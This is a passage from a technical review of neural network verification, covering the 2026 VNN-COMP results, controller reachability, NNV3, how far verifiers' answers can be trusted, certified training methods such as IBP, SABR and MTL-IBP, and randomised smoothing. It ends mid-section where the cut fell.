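Proof sharing instead reuses successful proofs. Suppose the verifier has proved that the network gives the right answer whenever the neurons in layer 2 stay within certain ranges. These ranges form a template. If a new query's ranges at layer 2 fit inside the template, the proof is complete and the verifier can skip the remaining layers. If 60% of queries match at layer 2 of a seven-layer network, the verifier processes four layers per query on average, which makes it at most 1.75 times as fast, before counting the time spent making and checking templates.

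*Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (Das, Ugare and colleagues, 2026) tested proof sharing on attacks that change only a few pixels, which can produce tens of thousands of queries for one image. With templates at fixed layers, verification ranged from 1.91 times as fast to 14% slower. The largest speedups came on networks trained to be provably robust. On ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 networks, no query matched a template, so checking for matches only added time.

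A template works poorly when different queries leave different neurons undecided, because it has to be wide enough to cover all of them and the resulting bounds may be too loose to prove anything. Das and colleagues therefore first test 200 sample queries per image, then either choose the layers and the number of templates or turn templates off. This was 1.13 times as fast on average as using fixed layers, and where templates could not help, it cut the average slowdown from 10.1% to 1.6%. The tests covered only incomplete verifiers on small MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, so the gains may not carry over to branch and bound or to larger networks.

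## Which networks and tasks can verifiers handle today?

At the verification competition of July 2026, the best verifier settled 94% of the 3,373 queries in the main track. It handled networks with more than 60 million parameters, but failed on many queries about networks with only 70,000. More than a third of its answers were counterexamples, which show that a network is unsafe.

### The 2026 competition

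The competition, VNN-COMP, has run every year since 2020. Researchers propose benchmarks, each a set of related queries, and the organisers run every verifier on cloud machines of equal cost. The top eight teams in 2026 all chose a machine with a 24 GB GPU. Whoever proposes a benchmark also sets a time limit for each query, and these limits normally total no more than six hours per benchmark. Most queries therefore have a limit of less than two minutes, and a verifier that fails in the competition might succeed with more time.

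Verifiers lose 150 points for each wrong answer. On each benchmark, the verifier with the most points scores 100, and the others score in proportion. The main track had 24 benchmarks, so the highest possible total was 2,400. Ladner and colleagues list 13 verifiers, six of which appear below.

| Verifier | Score | Queries settled | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 93.8% | 1 |
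| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 92.1% | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 79.4% | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 78.2% | 94 |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 59.0% | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 46.0% | 14 |

The team behind α,β-CROWN has won the neural network verification competition VNN-COMP six years running. Wyllie (2024), in *Zhang team reaches new heights in neural network verification*, reported its fourth win in a row. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, ranked α,β-CROWN first again, ahead of NeuralSAT and PyRAT. The 2025 main track had only 16 benchmarks, so the 2024 and 2025 totals are not comparable.

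Vibecheck was new in 2026. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak, one of the organisers, built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It combines methods from earlier verifiers, and it beat tools that research groups had been developing for years.

SuperSimple searches for a counterexample with PGD, then tries to prove the property with CROWN and α-CROWN, and never splits a query. Its 46% is a rough guide to what a non-specialist can expect from simple methods. It settled 149 of 150 queries about malware detectors. It proved nothing on CIFAR-100 or Tiny-ImageNet, partly because the proposers had removed the queries that plain CROWN could prove.

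### Parameter count is a poor guide

The table shows how α,β-CROWN did on six benchmarks. The third column gives how many of a network's inputs may vary in a query.

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs that may vary | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 20 | 12 | 0 |
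| VGG16 on ImageNet | 138 million | one pixel to all 150,528 values | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| ResNets on CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| ResNet on Tiny-ImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| vision transformers on CIFAR-10 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

The collision-avoidance networks advise an aircraft which way to turn, based on five measurements. With so few inputs, a verifier can split the input ranges instead of the neurons. Halving all five ranges gives 32 boxes, each with much tighter bounds. Doing the same for a network with 3,072 inputs would give 2^3,072 boxes. When researchers first posed the verification queries for the collision-avoidance networks, some took days and others never finished. In 2026 three verifiers settled all 186 queries, with a limit of 116 seconds per query.

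Large networks are also easier to verify when they have few inputs. The lattice networks have only two inputs and many of their parameters are zero, so α,β-CROWN handled them easily even at 67 million parameters.

Verifying VGG16, a well-known image classifier, is a less convincing success than the network's size suggests. The benchmark has only 18 queries, with an average time limit of 20 minutes, and some of them allow only a single pixel to change. Others allow every value in the image to change, but Ladner and colleagues do not say by how much. The changes are almost certainly tiny, because ordinary networks tend to lose nearly all their accuracy when an attack can change each value by up to 4/255.

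The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller than VGG16 and have only two or three layers, but α,β-CROWN settled 61.5% of the queries about them, at a perturbation budget of 1/255. Transformers are hard to bound because their attention layers multiply values that all depend on the input, and straight lines approximate such products poorly. The test was also stricter, because each query had a limit of 100 seconds and the proposers had removed images that were easy to prove or that PGD could fool. The rate for all CIFAR-10 images could be quite different.

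Another verifier, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer queries. PGD had already removed most images with counterexamples, so a program that always answered "proved" would probably have scored just as well. ACT's result may be a real advance, but it needs an independent check because ACT gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks.

Choosing hard queries also makes networks trained to be verifiable look harder to verify than they are. On a new benchmark of such networks, α,β-CROWN settled 38 of 60 queries, but the proposer had deliberately picked 18 that α,β-CROWN had earlier failed to settle within 1,000 seconds each. Over the full test sets of the same six networks, it had failed on only 5% of 60,000 queries, though those failures alone took about 35 days of computing time.

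On CIFAR-10 at a perturbation radius of 2/255, α,β-CROWN timed out on 6.6% of queries for the standard network and 14.3% for a wider version. At 8/255, it timed out on 1.3% for each.

The object-detection benchmark simplifies the task by using a small version of the YOLO detector on 52-by-52-pixel images and requiring only that the detector still find the object with at least one box. α,β-CROWN settled 66 of the 72 queries, all with proofs. On traffic signs it settled 36 of 45 queries (80%), but all 36 answers were counterexamples. No verifier proved robustness for any traffic-sign query.

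### Tasks other than recognising images

Verifiers now settle nearly every competition query about several non-image tasks. The results below are again for α,β-CROWN.

| Task | Parameters | Inputs that may vary | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| predicting when an aircraft part will wear out | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| setting the output of power stations | 4,000 to 680,000 | 22 to 402 | 62 | 6 | 1 |
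| detecting malware | 102,000 to 1.5 million | about 4,000 | 121 | 29 | 0 |
| classifying sentences | 4,000 | 30 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| database lookups and video streaming | 33,000 to 37 million | 1 to 308 | 194 | 0 | 0 |

The properties often differ from adversarial robustness. For the aircraft part, some queries vary 2 to 16 sensor readings by 5% to 40% and check that the predicted lifetime stays within bounds. Others check that the prediction moves in the right direction when readings shift, or that it falls in an expected range under certain conditions. Seven verifiers settled all 62 queries, so this benchmark no longer shows which of the best tools is stronger.

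The power-grid networks are harder. They predict how much each power station should produce, and the verifier has to show that no allowed change in demand makes the prediction break a physical limit, such as the flow a transmission line can carry, by more than a set tolerance. The calculation involves ReLUs as well as sines and cosines, which many verifiers handle poorly. PyRAT settled 58% of the queries and NNV 28%. The proposers warn that the changes in demand do not exactly follow physical laws, so a proof here is not yet a guarantee about a real grid.

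The sentence benchmark tests two safety classifiers. One recognises when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine, and the other recognises medical questions, which a chatbot may answer harmfully. Each sentence was reworded in several ways, and a language model turned every version into 30 numbers. The verifier then checked whether the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the smallest box that contains all the versions.

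The property being checked does not hold for 61% of the boxes, though many points in a box may not correspond to any real sentence. Even when it is proved for a box, a new rewording could fall outside that box. The verified classifier has one hidden layer of 128 neurons, and the proof does not cover the much larger language model that produces its inputs.

### Controllers in a feedback loop

All the queries above concern a single run of a network. A network that steers a car or a drone runs repeatedly, and each output affects its next input. A verifier must therefore track every state the system could reach, and any overestimate at one step carries over into the next. If each step widened the range of possible states by 1%, the range would be 1.6 times as wide after 50 steps and 145 times as wide after 500.

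*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compared four tools on 12 such systems. The table shows how long three of the tools took to prove that a controller meets its requirement.

| Requirement | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| car keeps a safe distance when the one ahead brakes | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| quadrotor drone reaches a set height and stays there | 33 s | 3,466 s | not proved |
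| robot avoids an obstacle, ordinary controller | 412 s | 135 s | not proved |
| robot avoids an obstacle, controller trained for robustness | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s |
| pole stays balanced on a moving cart | smaller starting range only | not proved | no result |
| spacecraft keeps to its speed limit while docking | not proved | no result | not proved |

Results for the drone depended heavily on the tool. CORA proved the requirement about 100 times as fast as CROWN-Reach, while JuliaReach could prove it only from a starting range one hundredth as wide in each direction. For the robot, training the controller for robustness made CORA's proof about 180 times as fast.

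Nobody has fully solved the last two tasks. The cart's controller acts every 0.02 seconds for 10 seconds, or 500 steps, and CORA succeeded only when the starting range was shrunk to 40% of its original size in each dimension. The docking task has only 40 steps, but its speed limit is a nonlinear function of the distance to the other spacecraft, and the overestimates grew too large for a proof. The spacecraft stayed within the limit in simulations, so the controller may well be safe.

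These controllers are all small, with at most 1,000 neurons, five hidden layers and 12 inputs. Sasaki and colleagues used the same 12 systems as in 2025, and the tools proved essentially the same requirements. One tool became much faster, but this did not solve the open cases.

A proof about a controller also depends on the model of the system around it. The fourth tool, immrax, models the controller as reacting continuously, and it found that a pendulum controller breaks its requirement. The other three tools treated the same controller as acting every 0.05 seconds, as the benchmark specifies, and proved that it meets the requirement. Both results can be right, so an engineer has to know which timing matches the real machine.

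### Rounded weights, video and fairness

NNV, which came fifth in the 2026 competition, handles several problems that most verifiers cannot express. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) describes its latest version, published in September. The paper presents its experiments as small demonstrations, not as tests of how far the methods scale.

One addition to NNV3 covers errors in the weights instead of the input. Storing weights with 8 bits, for example, rounds each one by up to about 0.2% of the range of weights in its layer. In tests on an MNIST network with five hidden layers, NNV3 proved for 69 of 100 images that no rounding error up to this size in one of the layers would change the answer. An earlier method proved this for 13. This is useful for compressing networks to fit small devices, but the tests changed one layer at a time, and compression usually rounds every layer. NNV3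 also leaves out the further rounding that occurs when a compressed network runs.

NNV3 can also verify networks that process video. On four-frame clips made from MNIST digits, it proved 7 of 10 robust at 1/255, 2/255 and 3/255. Longer clips or larger frames take more memory and time. NNV3 also adds support for networks that work on graphs, such as a map of power lines. Tumlin and colleagues tested this on a model grid with 24 connection points.

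The fairness tests used two small networks trained on census data. For 87% to 89% of the people tested, NNV3 proved that changing a sensitive attribute alone would not change the prediction. When other features could also vary by up to 0.1, the share fell to between 22% and 27%. For the network with the wider hidden layer, the average verification time per person rose from less than a second to 99 seconds.

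NNV3 also has a statistical mode for networks too large for proofs. It runs the network on random allowed inputs and builds a set that should contain nearly all outputs. In a test on a small object detector, it used 9,230 samples to reach 99.9% confidence that at least 99.9% of random inputs give outputs inside the set. That many samples are enough because, if 0.1% of inputs gave outputs outside the set, the chance of drawing fewer than two of them would be less than 0.1%.

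Each check took about two minutes, and the time depends on how long the network takes to run, not on how many neurons are undecided. But attackers search for the rare input that breaks the network instead of choosing inputs at random, and that input could easily be among the 0.1% that the guarantee leaves out. This mode is therefore better suited to random faults than to adversarial examples.

NNV3 does not yet support attention layers, so it cannot handle transformers or today's language models.

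### How far to trust the answers

Running the network on a counterexample doesn't always confirm it, because rounding can differ between machines. If a verifier running on a GPU finds an input for which the wrong label scores 0.00003 higher than the right one, the right label might score 0.00002 higher on another machine.

Earlier competitions dealt with this by accepting counterexamples that violated a query's constraints by a small margin. But this tolerance slightly enlarged the set of allowed inputs, which changed the query. One verifier could correctly prove the original property while another found a counterexample just outside the allowed range, and the organisers could count both answers as correct.

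In 2026 the organisers required every counterexample to lie exactly within the allowed range, and re-ran each one on a CPU with fixed software. If the network's output missed the target by no more than 0.0001, the verifier still earned its points, but the organisers did not use the result to penalise a rival that had claimed a proof. Two contradictory answers can therefore still both earn points, but only in these borderline cases.

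Rounding can also undermine a proof, as Szász and colleagues showed with their sabotaged networks. PyRAT's developers say it accounts for rounding when it runs on a CPU, but they don't claim the same for GPUs, which it uses for large networks.

Checking a "proved" answer is harder still, because for most queries nobody knows the right answer. The organisers notice a false proof only if another verifier finds a counterexample, so they can miss many unsupported claims. SobolBox, for example, samples inputs, searches for extreme outputs and reports "proved" if it finds no violation, a method its developer calls unsound. It scored 100 on two benchmarks, and 204 of its "proved" answers were accepted. The organisers penalised only two of its answers in the whole main track.

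Benchmarks with known answers are a better test. One uses logic puzzles like those in the proof that verification is NP-complete. It encodes 100 puzzles as networks, 50 with a solution and 50 without. Four verifiers, including α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, got all 100 right. SuperSimple gave 14 wrong answers, even though it computes its bounds with the same code library as α,β-CROWN.

Another benchmark, SoundnessBench, contains counterexamples designed to be hard for PGD to find. Vibecheck settled 53 of its 60 queries without a mistake. On the same queries, α,β-CROWN settled 59 and got one wrong, and the penalty for the error put it behind Vibecheck. CORA found none of the hidden counterexamples but never claimed a false proof. Leaving a query unsettled is much less dangerous than answering it wrongly, because the user knows it is still open.

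Many of the wrong answers in the competition were probably faulty counterexamples, not false proofs. A verifier called Agate gave 955 wrong answers, mainly because of a last-minute bug in the code that wrote its counterexamples to a file. NeuralSAT gave 86 on the sentence benchmark alone. If it had given no answer to those queries, it would have finished third, about one point ahead of PyRAT.

The most reliable solution would be for verifiers to output proofs that a separate program can check. For branch and bound, such a proof could list the final cases and the linear bound that settles each one. The checker would recompute each bound with exact arithmetic and confirm that the cases cover every allowed input. It would not have to search for the proof, so it could be much simpler than the verifier and easier to trust.

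Some researchers have begun to build verifiers that produce such proofs, but Ladner and colleagues say that requiring them in the competition is a long-term goal. For now, the main evidence that most of α,β-CROWN's 1,982 proofs are correct is that no other verifier found a valid counterexample.

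## Does training for verifiability work beyond simple datasets?

Adversarially trained networks often resist attacks, but verifiers can rarely prove it. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024), in *CTBENCH*, trained a seven-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 against attacks of up to 2/255. It kept 72.4% accuracy under AutoAttack, but a verifier with 1,000 seconds per image could not prove any of the first ten test images robust. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, ran a similar test on 500 images and certified 1.2% of them.

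Certified training makes networks easier to verify by putting the verifier's bounds into the training loss. It works on harder datasets than MNIST, but it reduces clean accuracy, substantially so at larger perturbation budgets.

### Training on the bounds

The simplest method uses interval bound propagation and takes its name, IBP. For each training image and each wrong label, it computes a guaranteed lower limit on the correct label's lead in score. If m is that limit, the loss is:

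L = log(1 + sum of e^(−m) over the wrong labels)

Suppose there are only two labels, and the correct one leads by 4 on the unaltered image. The ordinary loss is 0.02. A PGD attack cuts the lead to 2, which gives an adversarial loss of 0.13. The interval bounds are looser and guarantee only that the lead never falls below −1, so the interval loss is 1.31. To reduce this loss, the network has to become robust and keep its intervals narrow.

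In an untrained network, the intervals are so wide that early training is unstable. Researchers therefore start from specially scaled weights and raise the perturbation budget slowly from zero. In De Palma's CIFAR-10 runs at 2/255, the increase takes 80 of the 160 epochs.

Networks trained for verifiability have fewer neurons that can be either on or off depending on the perturbation, so branch and bound has fewer cases to examine. On MNIST with a perturbation budget of 0.1, Mao and colleagues found that an IBP network had about a third as many of these neurons as an adversarially trained one.

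### Why looser bounds can train better

Tighter bounds are usually worse for training in practice, even though they prove more about a finished network. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, trained small convolutional networks with five kinds of bounds and certified each network with the bounds used to train it.

| Bounds | MNIST, 0.3 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Loss without jumps | Low sensitivity to weights |
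|---|---|---|---|---|
| intervals (IBP) | 86.8% | 29.0% | yes | yes |
| hBox | 83.7% | 20.0% | no | yes |
| intervals, then CROWN for the output | 75.4% | 24.3% | no | no |
| CROWN | 70.2% | out of memory | no | no |
| DeepZ | 69.8% | 22.8% | yes | no |

IBP has the loosest bounds of the five. hBox tightens them by using exact formulas for neurons that are always on or always off, and DeepZ encloses each remaining neuron between two parallel lines.

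If training always found the best weights, a strictly tighter method would never do worse than a looser one, because it could prove everything the looser one can about the looser method's best network. The problem must therefore be that training fails to find the best weights. Jovanović and colleagues attribute this failure to two properties of the loss.

One is that the loss can jump. Suppose a network outputs ReLU(x + w) + 1, where x lies between −1 and 1 and training adjusts w. For any w between −1 and 1, the lowest possible output is 1. CROWN bounds the ReLU from below with a line of slope 0 or slope 1, whichever fits better. When w is just below 0, it uses slope 0 and gets the exact lower bound of 1. When w is just above 0, it switches to slope 1 and the bound drops to about 0. The network has barely changed, and the gradient doesn't reflect the drop. The interval bound stays at 1 throughout.

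The other property is sensitivity, which concerns how the bounds change as training shifts the weights. When the first layer's weights change, interval bounds change piecewise linearly. CROWN and DeepZ use slopes that are ratios computed from earlier bounds, and these ratios compound from layer to layer. With two hidden layers of 100 neurons, the output bound can be a ratio of polynomials of degree up to 60,000, and gradient descent can easily get stuck on such a complicated function.

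This explanation fits the table, but testing one property at a time is hard. When Jovanović and colleagues removed the jumps from CROWN, its bounds became much looser and the results got worse. None of their modified methods beat intervals.

Some methods start training with tighter bounds and gradually switch to interval bounds. Mao and colleagues tuned one of these, CROWN-IBP, as carefully as IBP. It certified more CIFAR-10 images than IBP at 2/255 (57.1% versus 56.0%) but fewer at 8/255 (32.6% versus 35.3%).

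### Mixing attacks with bounds

Attacks underestimate the worst-case loss and intervals overestimate it, so newer methods aim for something in between.

SABR computes intervals over a small box around an attacked image instead of over the whole budget. For the red value of 120 from earlier, with a budget of 8, IBP would use the full range from 112 to 128. If PGD pushes the value to 128 and the small box is a quarter as wide, SABR uses only the range from 124 to 128. SABR's intervals then stay narrower than IBP's through the network.

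MTL-IBP computes both losses and takes a weighted average:

L = (1 − w) · L(attack) + w · L(interval)

De Palma used a weight w of 0.004 for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 0.5 at 8/255. In the two-label example, these weights give losses of 0.13 and 0.72. At the smaller weight the interval loss makes up only 4% of the total, but that seems to be enough. De Palma's MTL-IBP networks averaged 63.2% certified accuracy at 2/255, compared with 1.2% for the network trained on attacks alone. (The training schedules also differed, so the weight may not explain the whole gap.)

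Neither of these losses is a true upper bound on the worst-case loss, so a low training loss does not guarantee robustness. That guarantee comes from running a sound verifier on the trained network.

### Results on harder datasets

Earlier papers on certified training used different verifiers, time limits and amounts of tuning. Mao and colleagues re-ran the main methods with one network design, one verifier and a systematic search for good settings. Each table cell gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy.

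| Training | MNIST, 0.3 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Tiny-ImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 99.5% / not tested | 91.3% / not tested | 91.3% / not tested | 48.0% / not tested |
| PGD | 99.4% / about 0% | 88.7% / about 0% | 78.7% / about 0% | 46.8% / about 0% |
| IBP | 98.5% / 93.8% | 67.5% / 56.0% | 48.5% / 35.3% | 26.8% / 19.8% |
| SABR | 98.7% / 93.7% | 77.9% / 63.6% | 52.7% / 35.3% | 30.6% / 21.0% |
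| MTL-IBP | 98.7% / 93.9% | 78.8% / 64.4% | 54.3% / 35.4% | 36.0% / 27.7% |

The zeros for PGD rest on ten images each, so the true figures could be several per cent or more.

On MNIST, the best certified training methods lower clean accuracy by less than one point, even for large perturbations of up to 0.3. On Tiny-ImageNet, MTL-IBP lowers it by 12 points, even though each pixel value can change by only one intensity level. MTL-IBP's certified accuracy there is 27.7%, but the same network classifies only 48.0% of unaltered images correctly even with ordinary training.

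The verifier proves robustness for 95% of the MNIST images that MTL-IBP networks classify correctly. The share is 82% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, 65% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 77% on Tiny-ImageNet. Certified training therefore still produces networks that can be verified on harder images. Their overall certified accuracy is low largely because they misclassify many images even without perturbation.

The perturbation budget matters as much as the dataset. Raising it from 2/255 to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 reduces MTL-IBP's clean accuracy by 24.5 points and its certified accuracy by 29. At 8/255, MTL-IBP's accuracy under attack is 36.0%, compared with 35.9% for the PGD-trained network, whose clean accuracy is 24 points higher. A developer who needs resistance to attacks but not a proof of it would therefore do better with adversarial training.

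Different methods also fail on the same images. On MNIST at 0.3, six certified training methods all failed on 452 of the 10,000 test images. If their failures were independent, there would be almost no such images. Some images may be harder, but all six methods rely on intervals and may share the weaknesses of that approach.

### Learning from a robust teacher

Adversarially trained networks have higher clean accuracy than certified ones, so De Palma's method, CC-Dist, uses one as a teacher for a certified network of the same design. The student trains on a mixed loss similar to MTL-IBP's, plus a penalty on differences between its activations and the teacher's. The penalty compares the teacher's activations on the unaltered image with the student's activations on the attacked image, which are widened by a fraction of the student's interval bounds.

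The table gives averages over six runs, again with clean accuracy first. ImageNet64 is ImageNet with the pictures shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels.

| Dataset and budget | Without a teacher | With a teacher |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.8% / 63.5% | 81.6% / 64.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.1% / 34.9% | 55.2% / 35.1% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 1/255 | 41.3% / 26.5% | 43.9% / 27.6% |
| ImageNet64, 1/255 | 26.4% / 13.6% | 28.6% / 14.1% |

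The teacher improves clean accuracy more than certified accuracy, and at 8/255 the certified gain is within the margin of error. The teacher has to be robust, since students of ordinary networks did worse.

On ImageNet64, the hardest dataset in these comparisons, the student provably classifies 14.1% of images correctly when an attack can change each colour value by up to one level. The teacher classifies 40.3% correctly with no attack. The student's provable accuracy is higher than earlier certified training achieved, but too low for most practical purposes.

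*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) uses a simpler penalty. Its method, AD-CERT, trains the student to match its label probabilities on an attacked image to the teacher's on the unaltered image, and adds the interval loss. The student's clean accuracy is 0.6 points below its teacher's on MNIST at radius 0.3, 9.5 points below on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, and 19.9 points below on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

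Melis and colleagues also re-ran CC-Dist with their own teacher and with settings mostly chosen for AD-CERT. It certified 59.8% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, compared with De Palma's average of 64.4%. Melis and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning might narrow the gap. Their re-run is better evidence that CC-Dist depends on its teacher and settings than that AD-CERT is superior.

### How much of the progress is tuning?

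*Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) gave older methods a much more thorough search, with 300 training runs per method on each benchmark. The next table compares two of these older methods with the new ones from 2026. De Palma's row comes from a single run, so it differs slightly from the averages above.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Tiny-ImageNet, 1/255 |
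|---|---|---|---|
| CC-Dist, from De Palma | 81.6% / 64.6% | 55.1% / 35.5% | 43.8% / 27.9% |
| AD-CERT, from Melis and colleagues | 79.2% / 65.1% | 53.7% / 35.8% | 40.1% / 28.2% |
| MTL-IBP, retuned by Kaulen and colleagues | 79.9% / 64.5% | 54.2% / 35.3% | 39.8% / 30.7% |
| SABR, retuned by Kaulen and colleagues | 80.2% / 64.4% | 56.1% / 34.3% | 42.1% / 27.4% |

On Tiny-ImageNet, the retuned MTL-IBP certifies 2.5 percentage points more than AD-CERT at almost the same clean accuracy, so AD-CERT no longer has the best certified accuracy there. SABR gained even more from tuning. Its certified accuracy rose from 21.0% in Mao's benchmark to 27.4%, and its clean accuracy rose from 30.6% to 42.1%.

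Results at 8/255 have improved little for years. Retuned plain IBP certifies 35.4%, within 0.1 points of MTL-IBP, though its clean accuracy is about three points lower. Kaulen and colleagues found that repeating a training run could shift results by about half a point, so the ranking at this budget means little. The best result at 8/255 in Melis's comparison is 40.4%, from SortNet, a network whose design limits how quickly its output can change. However, SortNet does much worse on Tiny-ImageNet than the methods above.

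All these figures are probably too high, because researchers in this field usually choose settings by checking results on the test images. When Kaulen and colleagues chose settings on held-out training images instead, the CIFAR-10 results were almost always worse. Some of that drop may come from training on fewer images.

The final proofs also take a lot of computation. Verifying the retuned SABR networks on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 took 1,585 hours with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Lowering the limit to 100 seconds cut this to 227 hours, and the same networks still ranked highest.

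### A claim that interval training fails on CIFAR-10

*Veriphi* (Deshmukh, Savin and Arya, 2026) reaches a very different conclusion. It reports that IBP does best on MNIST but fails on CIFAR-10. At a perturbation budget of 0.006 on CIFAR-10, 1% of images can be verified for the IBP-trained network, compared with 67% for the PGD-trained one. The paper recommends PGD training for practitioners who want certificates on complex datasets.

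On CIFAR-10, the two networks were trained with different perturbation budgets. The PGD network was trained at 8/255 (about 0.031), five times the budget used in the test, and the IBP network at 2/255 (about 0.008), only 1.3 times the test budget. Any difference between them could therefore come from the budget, the method or both.

The table sets their CIFAR-10 results beside those from the other studies.

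| Training and source | Training budget | Test budget | Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP, Deshmukh and colleagues | 2/255 | 0.008 | 0% |
| IBP, Mao and colleagues | 2/255 | 2/255 (0.008) | 56.0% |
| PGD, Deshmukh and colleagues | 8/255 | 0.008 | 58% |
| PGD, De Palma | 2/255 | 2/255 (0.008) | 1.2% |
| PGD, De Palma | 8/255 | 8/255 (0.031) | 0.0% |

The two IBP rows use the same training budget and nearly the same test budget, so IBP itself does not fail on CIFAR-10. Deshmukh and colleagues used a small recursive network with about 191,000 parameters, and their result may be due to that design or to a problem in their training. The PGD rows conflict less directly, because a small network trained well beyond the test budget could be easier to verify than De Palma's network.

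Their percentages also don't seem to measure certified accuracy. If they did, the PGD network's score of 94% at a budget of 0.001 would require clean accuracy of at least 94%. Mao's larger convolutional network reaches only 91.3% with ordinary training and 78.7% with PGD training at 8/255. Perhaps the 94% is calculated only over images the network classifies correctly, or includes images whose label is wrong but doesn't change. The published tables don't give the clean accuracy needed to tell.

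The MNIST results have a more basic problem: the share verified rises as the budget grows. For the IBP network, it rises from 18% at a budget of 0.01 to 47% at 0.04 and 78% at 0.08. The PGD network's share also rises, from 30% to 65%. This cannot happen for one network on a fixed set of images, because a proof that covers every change up to 0.08 also covers every change up to 0.01.

Sampling error cannot explain a rise of 60 points. Deshmukh and colleagues drew 512 random test images for each budget, so the images may differ between columns, but a sample that size has a margin of error of only about four points. Some of the figures must be wrong or come from different networks or checks. Until someone finds the cause, the claimed win for IBP on MNIST is also unreliable. Established results for IBP on MNIST are much higher, at 98.3% for a budget of 0.1, where Deshmukh and colleagues report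 75%. They trained their network at only 1/255, about a twenty-fifth of that budget.

They suggest that IBP fails on CIFAR-10 because its images have four times as many input values as MNIST's, though they acknowledge that the images are also more complex. Tiny-ImageNet images have four times as many values as CIFAR-10's, yet Mao's IBP network is still certified as robust on 19.8% of them, about three quarters of those it classifies correctly. So the number of inputs alone can't explain a result near zero on CIFAR-10.

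They also found that running a quick attack before the verifier made verification 5.5 times as fast on MNIST. The attack settled 40% of the images. If every image took equally long to verify, skipping 40% of them would make the process at most 1.7 times as fast, so the skipped images must have been unusually slow to verify, or something else differed between the runs.

### The logistics test

Deshmukh and colleagues also tested a network with 105.8 million parameters that plans cargo for the Airbus Beluga, which carries large aircraft parts. The network chooses one of ten actions for each of 821 jigs, the frames that hold the parts. They tried ten problems, allowing each problem's parameters to change by up to 5%. The verifier proved the network robust on four and found counterexamples for the other six, taking 2.6 seconds per problem on average.

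Ten problems are too few to estimate how often the network is robust. Even if they were a random sample, four successes would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 12% to 74%. The six counterexamples are more informative, because they show that small changes can disrupt the network's plans.

The test is also weak evidence that verification scales to large networks. The reported peak memory was 380 MB, but 105.8 million weights need 423 MB at the usual 32 bits each. The run may have used lower precision or covered only part of the network. Deshmukh and colleagues say that the four verified plans still meet their constraints, such as weight limits, after the changes. But the only proof condition they define compares the scores of different answers. Meeting it would show that the network keeps choosing the same actions, which doesn't prove that the cargo still fits.

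## Which guarantees are available for large image classifiers?

Branch and bound rarely finishes on networks that classify full-size photographs, and the best certified training method in the comparisons above certified only 14% of images on a downscaled version of ImageNet. Two other methods work on full-size ImageNet images and certify against changes measured by ℓ2 distance. Randomised smoothing can certify 54% of test images against any change of length up to 1, but it has to classify about 10,000 noisy copies of each image. A Lipschitz network needs only one pass per image and certifies 22% at the same radius.

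### A vote over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing builds a new classifier from an existing network, called the base classifier. The new classifier makes many copies of the image, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value in each copy, and runs the base classifier on each one. It returns the label that the base classifier predicts most often.

A small attack hardly changes the vote, because the noisy copies of the attacked image look much like those of the original. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved exactly how much protection this gives. Let p be the share of all possible noisy copies that vote for the winning label. No change with an ℓ2 length below R can then alter the winner, where:

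R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies less than z standard deviations above its mean, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. For example, Φ⁻¹(p) is 0 when p is 50%, 1.28 when p is 90% and 3.09 when p is 99.9%.

The formula assumes the worst possible base classifier. An attack of length r moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by r. The winner loses the most votes when the boundary between the labels is flat and perpendicular to the attack, and its share then falls from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ). With σ = 0.5 and p = 90%, an attack of length 0.5 can lower the share to 61%. The certified radius is 0.64, the length at which the share can fall to 50%.

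This version assumes all the other votes could go to one other class. Cohen and colleagues also give a longer formula that uses the second-place class's share of the votes and can certify a larger radius. Neither version assumes anything about the base classifier, so smoothing works with a network of any size or design.

The noise makes classification harder. Cohen and colleagues trained their base classifiers on noisy images because an ordinary network would rarely recognise them. A larger σ allows larger radii but hides more of the image. On ImageNet, clean accuracy fell from 67% at σ = 0.25 to 44% at σ = 1.

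### What a larger radius costs

Nobody can try every possible noisy copy, so the program estimates p from a sample and uses a lower confidence bound in its place. In the best case all n copies in the sample vote for the same label. With 99.9% confidence, the bound is then 0.001^(1/n), which gives these radii at σ = 0.5:

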